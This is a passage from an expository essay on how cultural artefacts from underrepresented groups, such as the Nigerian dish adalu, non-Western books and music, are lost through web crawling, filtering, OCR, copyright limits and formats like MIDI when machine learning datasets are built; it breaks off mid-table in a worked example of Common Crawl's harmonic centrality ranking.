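# How underrepresented cultural artefacts are lost when machine learning datasets are made

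## Long tails, cultural artefacts and how a training set is made

A training dataset is the text, images or sound that a machine learning model learns from. The large models behind chatbots and image generators need billions of items, and their developers take most of them from the public web. A few cultures account for much of that material, and most others appear rarely. The gaps tend to be widest for marginalised groups, meaning those with little power over what others record and publish about them. Their foods, artworks, songs, texts and customs are often missing from the finished dataset.

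Some underrepresented cultural artefacts never reached the web. Others did, but dataset builders discarded them, nearly always with software and without anyone looking at them. The distinction matters because a better filter cannot recover a recipe that nobody wrote down.

### From a kitchen to a training set

Adalu, a Nigerian dish of beans and maize, is one of three Nigerian pottages in World Wide Dishes, along with úkwà and akìdì. Volunteers filled this dataset with dishes from their own lives. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared it with *WorldCuisines* (2024), a larger food dataset that draws on Wikipedia and Wikimedia. They found that *WorldCuisines* had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which was attached to many countries and illustrated with a photograph of potato pottage with truffle. Of the 765 dishes in World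 Wide Dishes, 462 had no match in *WorldCuisines*, although the search compared spellings and so may have missed dishes listed under a different accent or transliteration.

Adalu can be lost at several points before it reaches a model. It may never be recorded at all, because people often learn to cook by standing next to someone who knows how. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), which recounts how World Wide Dishes was made, describes a contributor from Cameroon who could not find accurate information online about some local dishes and asked their mother and grandmother instead.

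Or a record exists, but on paper or tape. Until someone scans the cookbook or transcribes the radio programme, no program can copy it.

Once the recipe is online, a crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, still has to find it. Most open text corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of regular web snapshots. These snapshots hold only part of the web, and they leave out recipes shared in a WhatsApp group or kept behind a login.

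The next step is filtering. Curation covers all the choices that turn raw material into a training set, and for text it usually follows roughly these steps. Software strips the menus and code from each page. A language identification program predicts which language each page is in and drops pages it cannot identify. Simple rules discard pages that are too short or too repetitive, and a blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. A quality classifier, a model that scores text by its resemblance to examples somebody chose as good, removes the low scorers. The builders then delete duplicates and decide in what proportions to mix their sources. For images, the central step is often a CLIP filter, which keeps a picture and its caption only if a model called CLIP scores them as a match. The order and thresholds vary between datasets. A page about adalu in Yoruba could fail at the language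 step, and a photograph captioned only "adalu" could fail the CLIP filter if CLIP never learned the word.

Even if the page passes all of this, it may have little effect on the model, because it is one document among billions and models generally do worse on what they have seen less. The remaining documents are used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then select new, smaller datasets for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason.

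The truffle photograph is a different kind of loss. The dataset did include "pottage", but adalu was no longer distinct because three dishes had been grouped under that label.

### What counts as a cultural artefact

A cultural artefact is a product of a group's culture, such as a dish, a garment, a building, a song or a ritual, or a record of such a product. Hall and colleagues include both tangible objects and intangible practices, provided they have a symbolic tie to cultural identity. In the survey that began the dataset *DOSA* (2024), people in different parts of India listed a similarly broad range of artefacts, from local dishes and textiles to dance forms and political figures. A dataset contains only records of these products. If a filter removes the last web page about adalu, a Nigerian dish, a model can no longer learn about it from that dataset, even though Nigerians still cook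 it.

Researchers cannot count cultures directly, so they use proxies. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and reports that many use language, region, nationality or demographic group as a proxy for culture, although each captures a different aspect of it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examines 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and finds that 36% use nationality as a proxy. In roughly 37% of these 57 papers, the researchers acknowledge that their proxy is too limited to represent a whole culture or too coarse to show the variation within a group.

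Language is a popular proxy for culture because every text has one, but speakers of the same language can live in very different settings. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Sorting by country groups together people who may not share a language, and some labels are broader still. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) points to a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Even in a careful project like World Wide Dishes, to which Nigeria contributed the most dishes (103), an organiser noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, were under-represented. Finer demographic categories have their own bias because researchers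 mostly take them from Western debates about diversity. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) names caste as a category that is left out for this reason.

The remaining option is a list of named objects. *CuRe* (2025), a test of image generators, uses 300 artefacts, 50 each from architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and people. Such lists make counting easy but leave out whatever has no name or no picture. Chakraborty and colleagues note that work on images covers food, clothing and landmarks well and gestures much less. *CuRe* also collects its artefacts by querying Wikimedia, so a dish that is missing from Wikimedia cannot appear in the test. This seems a more serious problem for studying loss, because measurements that start from such a list will tend to understate how much is missing.

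### The long tail

Take any collection, count how often each item appears, and rank the items from most to least frequent. In many collections the counts fall roughly as a power law:

f(k) = C / k^α

Here f(k) is the count of the item at rank k, C is the count of the top item, and α sets how steeply the counts fall with rank. With α = 1, the hundredth item appears a hundredth as often as the first. The few frequent items are the head and the many rare ones are the long tail. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), an image recognition survey, applies the term to datasets in which a few classes have a huge number of examples and the others have only a few.

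The table gives real counts from two collections. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022) counted the concepts in a set of about 12 million image captions, and *WorldCuisines* lists its food entries by country.

| What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|
| Captions: "view", the most frequent concept | 185,363 |
| Captions: "candle holder", at rank 10,000 | 501 |
| Food entries: United States | 216 |
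| Food entries: Japan | 182 |
| Food entries: Peru | 22 |
| Food entries: Cameroon | 8 |
| Food entries: Fiji | 5 |

If the captions follow a power law, the two counts imply an α of about 0.64, but two points are too few to confirm a power law. More than 570,000 concepts rank below "candle holder". The top eight countries account for about 54% of the entries in the food dataset. The dataset in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (2024), drawn from Wikidata, is even more uneven. Italy has 2,975 entries and only eight countries have more than 200, although one dish can have several entries in different languages.

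A claim that a group is under-represented needs a baseline, not just a low count, and studies choose different baselines. Fiji has fewer than a million people, so its five dishes are more per person than the United States' 216. India, with 129 dishes and about 1.4 billion people, has far fewer per person than either. Yet *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that India had the highest raw count of any place in the cultural passages of the pretraining and fine-tuning data it examined. Population may not be the right baseline either, since nobody knows how many distinct dishes a country has.

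Rarity also comes in different kinds. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort the knowledge that language models tend to lose along four dimensions:

- linguistic, which takes in small languages, dialects and the mixing of languages
- cultural and geopolitical, such as holidays that are little known in the Global North
- specialised, such as rare diseases, local statutes and old crafts
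- temporal, which covers both events after a model's training data ends and a past that archives digitised late or unevenly

They say that the literature has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and they treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for it. Their taxonomy synthesises other people's findings and adds no new counts. It is useful here mainly because its dimensions overlap, so a handwritten Yoruba recipe from the 1950s would be rare in at least three of these ways. *The Culture Funnel* similarly says that writing about a rarely mentioned region is likely to be in a rarely used language, which makes it doubly hard to learn.

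### The arithmetic of loss

The share of items that a filter keeps is its retention rate. Suppose a group supplies a share s of a dataset, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the group's items and a fraction b of everything else. The group's new share is

s′ = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose a dataset has a million images, 20,000 of them (2%) from one region. A filter keeps 15% of the region's images and 30% of the rest, which leaves 3,000 and 294,000. The region's share falls to about 1.0%. A second filter with the same rates leaves 450 and 88,200, and the share falls to about 0.5%. Exclusion amplification occurs when a filter removes data from an already under-represented group at a higher rate than it removes other data.

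If a equals b, the group's share stays the same, however much the filter removes. Otherwise, each filter multiplies the group's odds (its items divided by everyone else's) by a/b, so small gaps compound. Five filters in a row that each keep the group's items at nine tenths of the rate for other items cut its odds by about 41%, though none of the five would look alarming in an audit. This calculation assumes that the rates hold at every step. If two filters remove items for the same feature, the first will already have removed most of them, so the second will do less damage than its rate on raw data suggests.

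Shares say little about whether a particular artefact disappears altogether. For that, suppose an artefact has n records and each has a chance r of surviving the whole process. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 5%, an artefact with 5 records has about a 23% chance of appearing in the dataset at all. With 50 records the chance is about 92%, and with 500 it is almost certain to appear. So even a filter that treats every record alike will entirely remove many rare artefacts and almost no common ones.

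The formula assumes that records survive or fail independently of one another, which is often false. Records of the same artefact may sit on the same website, share a language that the software misreads, or contain the same blocked word. In the extreme case, either all of them survive or none do, and the chance that at least one survives is 5% whether there are 5 records or 500. Records of obscure artefacts seem especially likely to share such weaknesses, so 23% is probably too high for them.

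### A natural shape or a produced scarcity

Some researchers use "long tail" to describe nature itself, where some bird species, for example, are rare. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), a paper on recognising species in photographs, held that images in the real world follow a long-tailed distribution and that researchers should build algorithms for collections that mirror it. Badhe and colleagues take a related view of language models, calling the problem "a structural feature of learning from heavy-tailed distributions".

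Hall and colleagues argue that the scarcity of data about marginalised groups has historical causes. The first version of their paper calls it "relative (and manufactured)". European colonisers kept the written record of much of Africa, flattened the differences between its peoples and drew borders across them. Today, material from the same groups is less likely to exist in digital form and more likely to be filtered out. The revised version keeps this history, but its introduction speaks more mildly of technical and systemic causes. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) gives a similar account of languages, which colonial powers suppressed and later institutions were slow to digitise.

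*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) provides the best numerical evidence for this side. It scores 7,613 languages on offline strength and online presence. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one, so online presence does not simply follow speaker numbers. The paper places about 2,000 languages in the same position as Javanese and describes them as having millions of speakers. That description overstates the evidence, because a language qualifies by scoring above the median for strength and below it for online presence, and the median language is small. The web counts also rely on language-identification tools that recognise only a fraction of the world's languages, so some of the absence may be a failure to detect. These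 problems are much less likely to explain the difference between Javanese and Icelandic.

The phrase "low-resource language" has drawn the same complaint. Khanna and Li prefer "systematically under-resourced" because it points to decisions about investment. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) raises a more practical concern. It reviews 150 papers, distinguishes four aspects of "resourcedness" that the label covers, and recommends that authors state which resource is lacking.

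Dataset builders affect the length of the tail. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) reports a longer tail of visual concepts than its predecessor had, and attributes it to a large increase in scale from looser filters and to no longer replacing specific names with general categories. However, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that concept frequencies are strongly correlated across large image-text datasets. This could be because the datasets all reflect the same world, or equally because they all scrape the same web and filter it in similar ways.

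Much of this disagreement goes away once the shape of the curve is separated from the question of what ranks where on it. Some skew is probably unavoidable in any large collection, but a power law only describes how fast the counts fall. It doesn't explain why Icelandic would rank above Javanese. Even the bird data depended on people. According to the paper, a few thousand motivated birdwatchers spent about a year collecting it, and a species that lives where nobody watches would look rarer than it is. "Long tail" is a reasonable name for the shape, but treating it as an explanation makes it easy to stop looking for causes that somebody could fix.

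### What closed corpora hide

Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the training data for their main models, and many companies that release a model's weights also withhold its training data. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often adalu appears in this data or work out what a filter removed, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from open datasets.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) wanted to trace the foods and garments that a model names for 110 cultures back to its training documents. This requires a corpus that anyone can search, so they used the open model OLMo-7B and its training data, Dolma. They state that their findings apply only to that dataset.

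How far these results apply to closed models is a matter of judgement. The raw material surely overlaps, since all developers draw on the web, and the correlation between open image datasets suggests that the broad shape of the distribution would be similar. Retention rates could differ, because they depend on each developer's filters and thresholds. A developer may also license books, commission new data or weight small languages more heavily. A closed corpus could therefore contain more or less about adalu than Dolma does, and at present only its owner can check.

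## Collections of books, museum objects and recorded music

A crawler can copy only what is already online. Books, museum objects and older recordings are usually put online by libraries, museums and archives, which may have chosen their holdings a century ago. Researchers have counted the contents of several such collections by origin, and much of the skew in them predates any web crawl.

### A million volumes from Harvard

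Google began scanning books for Harvard Library in 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) turned the scans into a training dataset of about 242 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Their paper, *Institutional Books 1.0*, gives figures for nearly every step, so readers can see where volumes dropped out.

| Stage | Volumes left |
|---|---|
| Google's list of Harvard volumes | 1,075,899 |
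| Files that the team could retrieve | 1,004,977 |
| Volumes with usable text | 1,004,564 |
| Volumes with usable text and no known copyright | 983,004 |

The largest loss came at retrieval, and the team suspects that Google never scanned some of those volumes and held only their catalogue entries.

About 91% of the listed volumes reached the dataset, but the full list was already imbalanced between languages. According to Harvard's catalogue, 47.1% of the volumes are in English, 14.7% in German and 12.5% in French, or about 74% together. There are 21,102 volumes in Latin, nearly twice as many as in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese combined. Icelandic is well represented, as it is online, with 2,340 volumes compared with 1,850 in Japanese.

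Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Indonesian, Korean and Vietnamese are among the world's most widely spoken languages, but none of them is in the top 30. Neither is any language of sub-Saharan Africa, including Swahili and Yoruba. Serbian is 30th with 848 volumes, so none of the missing languages can have more than that.

This partly reflects what existed in print, since a language with no presses in 1900 would have had few printed books. But presses in Calcutta and Lucknow had issued thousands of titles in Bengali, Urdu and Hindi by then, so a shortage of books is a poor explanation for those three. More likely, Harvard bought what its scholars could read and its booksellers could supply. The choice of which volumes to scan may also have skewed the collection, because Harvard owns many more books than these.

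The collection looks more diverse when software identifies the languages. The team ran a language identification tool over short passages and detected 379 languages, but some of the results are hard to believe. The tool labelled 539 million tokens as Nigerian Pidgin, more than it labelled as Armenian. It also labelled 652 million as Interlingua, a constructed language published in 1951, and 537 million as Mozarabic, a medieval language of Spain that survives only in fragments. Given the age of the books, most of these tokens probably come from garbled or misread text in larger European languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that such detection is never fully accurate, and they publish the catalogue's language labels beside the software's so that users can compare them.

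### Copyright and the years after 1920

About 60% of the volumes carry a publication date between 1820 and 1920. Roughly a third have no usable date, so the share among dated volumes is about 89%. The counts fall after that period, from 131,338 volumes for the 1900s to 22,601 for the 1920s and 4,960 for the 1930s.

Copyright explains most of the fall. In the United States, copyright in books published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years from publication, so in 2026 anyone may copy a book published before 1931. Copying a later book usually requires permission, or research into whether its copyright has lapsed. Printers produced far fewer books in earlier centuries, and the collection has only 13,232 volumes from the 1700s. A public-domain rule therefore favours a single period, after publishers began printing on an industrial scale but long enough ago that their copyrights have expired.

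The rights check removed very few volumes. Cargnelutti and colleagues looked up each one in the records of HathiTrust, a digital library that many research libraries share, and found a known copyright for only 16,902, or 1.6%. Presumably, whoever chose which books to scan had already left out most newer ones. HathiTrust lists another 196,171 volumes as public domain only in the United States, so developers elsewhere may not be free to use them.

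For some cultures, the excluded years contain most of what their own writers have published. Nigeria, for example, became independent in 1960. Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a 1958 novel about Igbo village life, stays under US copyright until the end of 2053. Missionaries, traders and colonial officials wrote much of what appeared in print about Nigeria before 1931, so the rule affects whose accounts of a custom survive as well as how many. Cargnelutti and colleagues caution that the books contain racism and colonial attitudes, and that nobody assembled them to give a balanced view of any subject.

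Some dataset builders have gone beyond the public domain. *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, by Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), recounts how the hosts of The Pile, a well-known open text dataset that included a collection of books called Books3, eventually took the dataset offline after a copyright notice. Many models had already trained on it by then. Copying newer books would fill in some of the missing decades, but only with books that somebody has digitised.

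### Errors in text recognition

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts images of scanned pages into text that can be used to train a language model. It predicts each letter from its shape and surroundings, and works best on clean print in scripts and languages for which its developers had plenty of examples.

Some writing systems depend on small marks that text-recognition software has trouble reading. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ́* is a hoe and *ọkọ̀* is a vehicle. If the software drops the dots and accents, all three become *oko*, the word for a farm. Several Arabic letters differ only in the number or position of their dots. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, neighbouring consonants can fuse into a combined shape that the software has to recognise as a unit. A fluent reader can often correct such errors, but an automatic quality filter may classify the page as noise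 and discard it.

It is unclear how often this happens in the Harvard books. Google's quality score and the team's own both average about 88 out of 100, but English, German and French dominate those averages. The team's score relies on a language detector that covers only 80 languages, so a low score for a book in any other language could result from bad text recognition or from the detector not covering that language.

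Some material converts poorly to text in any language. When Cargnelutti and colleagues searched for English volumes whose text looked abnormal, they found mainly tables, graphs and sheet music. A printed songbook can therefore pass every step in making a dataset and still lose its melodies, leaving only lyrics and stray symbols.

One measure in the team's search scores a text by how close it comes to 1.25 tokens per word, roughly the average for the OpenAI tokenizer the team used. Texts in languages that this tokenizer splits into smaller pieces score lower, however accurate the scan is. The team warns that some of its text measures mislead across languages, and it chose not to rank the collection by them. A less careful dataset builder could easily use such a score as a filter and exclude accurately scanned texts in those languages.

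The team also wrote software to repair the text by rejoining broken lines and removing page numbers. It ran this only on volumes in the five most common languages (English, German, French, Italian and Spanish), which make up about 81% of the collection. This was reasonable given the small computing budget, but it left the less common languages with only the raw output.

### Museum collections online

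Google Arts and Culture, which opened in 2011 as the Google Art Project, gathers pictures from museums and galleries in almost every country. It held about six million images from some 2,500 institutions when Kizhner, Terras and colleagues published *Digital cultural colonialism*, a study of the site's contents as of summer 2019. Terras reports in *New paper*, a blog post on the study, that US institutions had supplied 82% of the items. Only 7.5% came from outside the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. Very few African institutions had contributed.

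Kazakhstan had about 4,000 pictures, but all of them came from NASA's archives and showed American and Russian astronauts, presumably because the Baikonur launch site is in Kazakhstan. No Kazakh institution had uploaded any content. A researcher who only counted images by country would have missed the absence of Kazakh culture. Something similar happened to the Nigerian pottages that shared a single dataset entry with a truffle dish.

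These figures date from 2019, and the site may have become more balanced since. They are also counts of items, so a single archive that uploads in bulk can outweigh hundreds of small museums. The site's skew affects a model only if dataset builders copy from the site. Terras argues that large aggregators will form a new digital canon that machine learning draws on. That is plausible, but these figures alone cannot establish it.

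Dataset builders are unlikely to page through a museum's website by hand, because it is much easier to download records through an API (an interface for programs) or from Wikidata, the open database related to Wikipedia. In *What do they make us see*, Zhitomirsky-Geffet, Kizhner and Minster (2023) compared the website, API and Wikidata databases of two large art museums, six in all. They found that the museums put different artworks into each database. On most measures, including the country of origin and the artist's nationality, the database behind the website's search page was more balanced than the API and Wikidata versions.

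So a visitor to the website may find an object that is missing from the version that is easiest to use for machine learning. Two museums are a small sample, and "balanced" depends on ethical criteria that the researchers chose. But the finding is relevant to much of the evidence about cultural data, since one of the food datasets in the previous section came from Wikidata and others drew on Wikimedia.

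Datasets also lose objects when art is defined narrowly. In *A Dataset for Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction*, Schneider, Göldl and colleagues (2026) collected more than 250,000 texts about artworks and annotated 200 of them to train software to identify names, materials and motifs. The texts, all in English or German, came from seven museums and art collections, five auction houses and Wikipedia. They say this excludes most utilitarian objects from the outset, such as coins, weapons, tools and carved wooden carts, because Western museums have long treated painting and sculpture as the standard forms of art. The loss is large for a culture whose finest carving is on its spoons and doorposts.

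Translation caused further losses. The team used a language model to translate the German texts into English, and they note that this can blur the difference between a "scene" and an "episode", a distinct event in a religious story. These losses are minor, and the dataset of 200 texts is far too small to influence a large model. The case is useful mainly because the researchers recorded what their selection left out, which few dataset builders do.

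Schneider and colleagues based their categories on Wikidata because they considered its coverage broader and more consistent than that of many individual institutions, which have their own regional focus. Wikidata spans far more museums than any one catalogue, but it can still hold a lopsided selection from each museum.

Pictures of museum objects may then face a filter that scores them for beauty, which researchers have tested on images from the Metropolitan Museum.

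### Hours of music by region

Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024), in *Missing Melodies*, searched the literature of eleven conferences and organisations and found 152 papers introducing music datasets, which together contain more than a million hours of audio. They report that about 86% of the hours come from the Global North and 14.6% from the Global South. The hours in their table give 14.1% for the South, which fits the 86% better. Their "North" consists of Europe, East Asia and America excluding Latin America, so Oceania counts as South.

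These percentages are based on only the 11,500 or so hours of audio that have a regional label, roughly 1% of the total. The table below shows the counts in *Missing Melodies* as shares and leaves out the two smallest regions. MusicBrainz is an open online catalogue of recordings.

| Region | Population | Songs in MusicBrainz | Labelled hours in datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 10% | 29% | 53% |
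| America, without Latin America | 8% | 57% | 8% |
| East Asia | 22% | 1% | 25% |
| South Asia | 27% | 1% | 5% |
| Middle East | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Latin America | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Africa | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |

Africa, with more than a billion people, accounts for 27.5 hours of audio, compared with over 6,000 for Europe.

Overall, the North has 0.66 times the South's population, but 6.58 times as many songs in the catalogue and 6.09 times as many hours of music in the datasets. Nearly all of the gap is therefore already present in the catalogue, and the step from catalogue to dataset does not widen it. The Harvard books were similarly imbalanced before the datasets were built.

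Regions within the South differ widely, however. Africa's share of the datasets is about an eighth of its share of the catalogue, while South Asia's is almost four times as large, perhaps because researchers have built dedicated collections of Indian classical music. The comparison is rough, because MusicBrainz is clearly a poor census of the world's recordings if East Asia accounts for 1% of it. The paper also gives Africa and Central Asia exactly the same number of songs, 945, so one of the two figures may be an error.

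Mehta and colleagues point to copyright rather than popularity to explain Europe's lead. Africa's 50 most-viewed songs on YouTube had about 4.5 billion views in total, compared with about 2.4 billion for Europe's. Researchers favour European classical music because it is often free to copy, while American pop, country and rock get less attention. As with the books, expired copyright gives older works a larger share of the training data, an advantage that recent recordings of living traditions lack.

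*Music for All* (2025), by Mehta, Chauhan, Choudhury and others, finds that only 5.7% of the total hours in existing music datasets come from non-Western genres, a much lower figure than *Missing Melodies* gives for music from outside the West. The two papers group music differently, but that cannot explain the gap. *Missing Melodies* counts East Asia as part of the North, and moving it to the other regions would widen the gap by raising their share of the labelled hours to nearly 39%.

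The way researchers label their datasets is a better explanation. Researchers who compile Carnatic or Turkish music normally name the region, because the region is their reason for compiling it. A large collection of pop and rock often has genre tags but no region label. The 11,500 labelled hours therefore probably overstate how much music comes from outside the West. Counting by genre across all the hours avoids this problem, so 5.7% is likely the better estimate for a model trained on all the available data.

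Music generators do seem to perform worse in genres that make up a small share of the data. *Identifying bias in generative music models* (2025), an article from Mehta's university, MBZUAI, links the 5.7% to generators' limited performance in those genres. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared 73,000 tracks from commercial generators with 93,000 real ones, covering musical styles from 79 countries, and found large disparities for Africa and Southern Asia. The makers of commercial generators seldom disclose their training data, so the outputs can show a gap without showing its cause.

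*Universal Music Representations?* (2025) evaluated general-purpose music models on several traditions and found that larger models usually did better on non-Western music. Results still declined for culturally distant traditions, so increasing model size seems to reduce the disadvantage without removing it. Mehta and colleagues therefore overstate the role of training data when they treat it as nearly self-evident that a model's performance in a style is proportional to the hours of that style it trained on.

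The usual tests may also miss some of the damage. Researchers often judge generated music with automatic measures, which use older audio models to compare one clip with another. Mehta and colleagues looked at the training clips of two such models and found guitar, piano or drums in 52% of the clips for one and 68% for the other. Sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appeared in under 3%. Scores based on these models may therefore barely reflect errors in a generated tabla part.

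### Tuning systems and file formats

A music dataset can also lose a tradition because its format cannot represent that tradition's notes. About half of the music generation papers that Mehta and colleagues surveyed worked with symbolic music, which stores a piece as a list of notes. The common format is MIDI, whose notes follow the twelve steps of a piano octave.

Musicians measure the distance between two pitches, with frequencies f₁ and f₂, in cents:

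distance = 1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

An octave is 1,200 cents, so each of the twelve piano steps is 100 cents. Turkish makam theory divides the same octave into 53 steps of about 22.6 cents. If software moves every pitch to the nearest piano note, four or five Turkish pitches become the same note, and the file does not record which of them the musician played.

*Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) acknowledges a limit in the design of its model, which composes and fills in music. The model uses MIDI's twelve-note vocabulary, so it cannot express the 53 steps of Turkish tuning, the quarter tones of Persian dastgah music or the gliding ornaments of Carnatic song. Its training collection, the Lakh MIDI dataset, is also almost entirely Western. Adding Persian pieces would do little for the tuning, because the conversion would first round their quarter tones to the nearest of the twelve notes.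 MIDI files can carry instructions that bend a note up or down, but a model that reads only the note numbers ignores them.

Models that work directly with sound avoid the limits of a restrictive format, but they can produce similar losses. According to Mehta and colleagues, the commercial generator Suno may round the microtones of Middle Eastern maqam music to the nearest Western notes, and a piece meant to imitate an Indian raga can come out as a Western pop tune played on a sitar. Their evidence is a set of listening examples, not a controlled test. If they are right, skewed training data can have much the same effect as a restrictive format.

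### Appraisal and archival silence

Archivists have long argued over what to keep. They call the decision appraisal, and Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, propose that machine learning should learn from how they make it. The paper describes the procedure at the Hoover Archives at Stanford:

- A mission statement names the subjects that the archive exists to document.
- A collection policy sets out what to collect and where to look for it.
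- Archivists appraise each offered collection for its fit, rarity, authenticity and value to future generations.
- While indexing the material, they may still discard single items as private or irrelevant.

Most dataset builders begin with what is available and then filter it. Jo and Gebru call this a laissez-faire approach and argue that it carries over two kinds of bias that exist before any collecting starts. Historical bias is inequality in the world that the data reflects, such as the scarcity of women among past presidents. Representational bias is the gap between what exists and what people have digitised.

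The Harvard books contain both historical and representational bias. If a language had few presses in 1900 because a colonial government discouraged them, its absence is historical bias, and scanning cannot recover books that were never printed. Bengali books that were printed but are missing from the collection are an example of representational bias, and somebody could still scan them. Adjusting the mixture of languages in the finished dataset would help with neither, since it can only repeat the books already in it.

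Archivists use the term "silence" for anything an archive leaves out, whether by chance, by circumstance or on purpose. The idea gained force when historians looked for records of the everyday lives of marginalised groups and found that they were missing. Archives had mostly kept the papers of governments and elites. Jo and Gebru write that archives began to document other people in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Much of what they have gathered since then is still under copyright, so public-domain datasets cannot include it.

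Desai and colleagues argue that pretraining datasets have become informal archives. They describe quality filtering as a form of appraisal, because it determines which texts are worth keeping. A crawl can also hold the last copy of a page that its owner has deleted. The main difference is that archivists record where material came from and why they kept it, while dataset builders usually say little about what they removed or why.

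Archives are an obviously flawed model for dataset makers, since they produced the gaps in the record in the first place. Professional appraisal by people from one class and country can exclude as much as a careless filter. Jo and Gebru accept that archives have faced this criticism, and they put much of their hope in mission statements and community-run archives. One of their examples is Harvard's Schlesinger Library, whose mission is to document women's lives. Its strengths include culinary history, which people once might well have thought not worth keeping. They also describe programmes that send equipment to rural areas so that people can digitise fragile sound and video recordings.

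Jo and Gebru concede that such work is slow and costs more than crawling, but it can be done at a fairly large scale. Desai and colleagues describe the ROOTS corpus, for which more than a thousand researchers from 60 countries assembled text in 59 languages. They also warn that asking marginalised communities to take part can simply give them more unpaid work. Some material is missing because communities choose to restrict access to it. Mukurtu, a system for managing collections, lets Indigenous communities decide who may see their material, a power they often lack over recordings held by outside archives.

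Record-keeping is probably the easiest archival habit to adopt at the scale of a pretraining dataset. The Harvard team flagged 41,366 likely duplicates without deleting them and published the original OCR text alongside the repaired version. If one of the team's decisions turns out to have harmed a small language, someone can find out and reverse it.

### What libraries add to the web

Library collections can widen the range of text used for training. Cargnelutti and colleagues offer the Harvard books for this purpose, noting that most training text comes from the English-speaking web. English makes up 44% of the tokens in their collection. Software detected at least a million tokens in each of 230 languages, and at least ten million in each of 105. They cite evidence that a few million tokens can make a real difference to a model for a language with little data.

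Some of the detections are doubtful, so fewer languages benefit than the software's results suggest, but some do, such as Welsh and Armenian. The catalogue lists 1,678 volumes in Welsh and 885 in Armenian, and the software's estimates of 607 million and 330 million tokens are plausible for collections of that size. A century of Armenian books covers subjects that few people have written about online. The books also provide long, edited texts for training, which are scarce on the web in many languages.

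How much a language benefits depends on whether it has a long history of print and whether a library abroad bought its books. Armenian, Welsh, Hebrew and Latin meet both conditions. Yoruba, with at most 848 volumes, benefits much less. Adalu, a home-cooked dish, may not appear in the books at all, because few publishers before 1931 would have printed its recipe and even fewer would have sold the book to Harvard.

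Scanning more of the same collections will not change that. Cargnelutti and colleagues are talking to other libraries that worked with Google, and they plan a newspaper dataset with the Boston Public Library. Both should add volume, and probably more English. A library in Ibadan or Kolkata could use the team's published software on a very different list of books. The repair step would need new training for other languages, and somebody would have to pay for the scanning. Copyright would still limit the use of recent books unless authors and publishers gave permission.

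## Common Crawl: which web pages are collected

A recipe for adalu is much more likely to be on somebody's website than in a Harvard book printed before 1931. Whether a model can learn from that website usually depends on Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of the web almost every month. Common Crawl says its October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models and found that 64% were trained on at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. But in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Baack sees little sign that developers have thought about the implications of using the archive.

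### How the crawler chooses pages

The crawler keeps a database of known addresses and uses it to draw up each list of pages to fetch. New addresses come from links on pages it has already saved, and from sitemaps and feeds, in which a site lists its own pages. Common Crawl announcements from 2018 and 2019 also describe a side crawl that started at the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed links for up to six steps. A domain such as example.org may contain many hosts, such as blog.example.org.

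The web has far more addresses than Common Crawl's crawler can fetch, so Common Crawl ranks hosts using a graph of the links between them. Each host gets a harmonic centrality score, which measures how easily a visitor could reach it by following links from all the others. The crawler visits higher-scoring hosts more often.

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three Common Crawl engineers (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) list other settings that affect which pages are collected, including budgets for each host, minimum centrality scores, and rules for revisiting and deleting addresses. A host budget limits how much the crawler takes from any one host, which reduces how much it collects from the largest sites. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, because the crawler obeys their restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

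Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that change slowly or never. This frees capacity for new pages, but it means that a snapshot may omit a page that the crawler saved a year earlier.

### Harmonic centrality on five sites

The harmonic centrality of a site v is

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v), summed over every other site u

Here d(u, v) is the fewest links needed to get from u to v. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no route to v adds nothing.

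Suppose the web consisted of the five sites below.

| Site | Sites that link to it | Distances from the other four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | newspaper, magazine, blog, recipe site | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Newspaper | encyclopedia, magazine | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3 |
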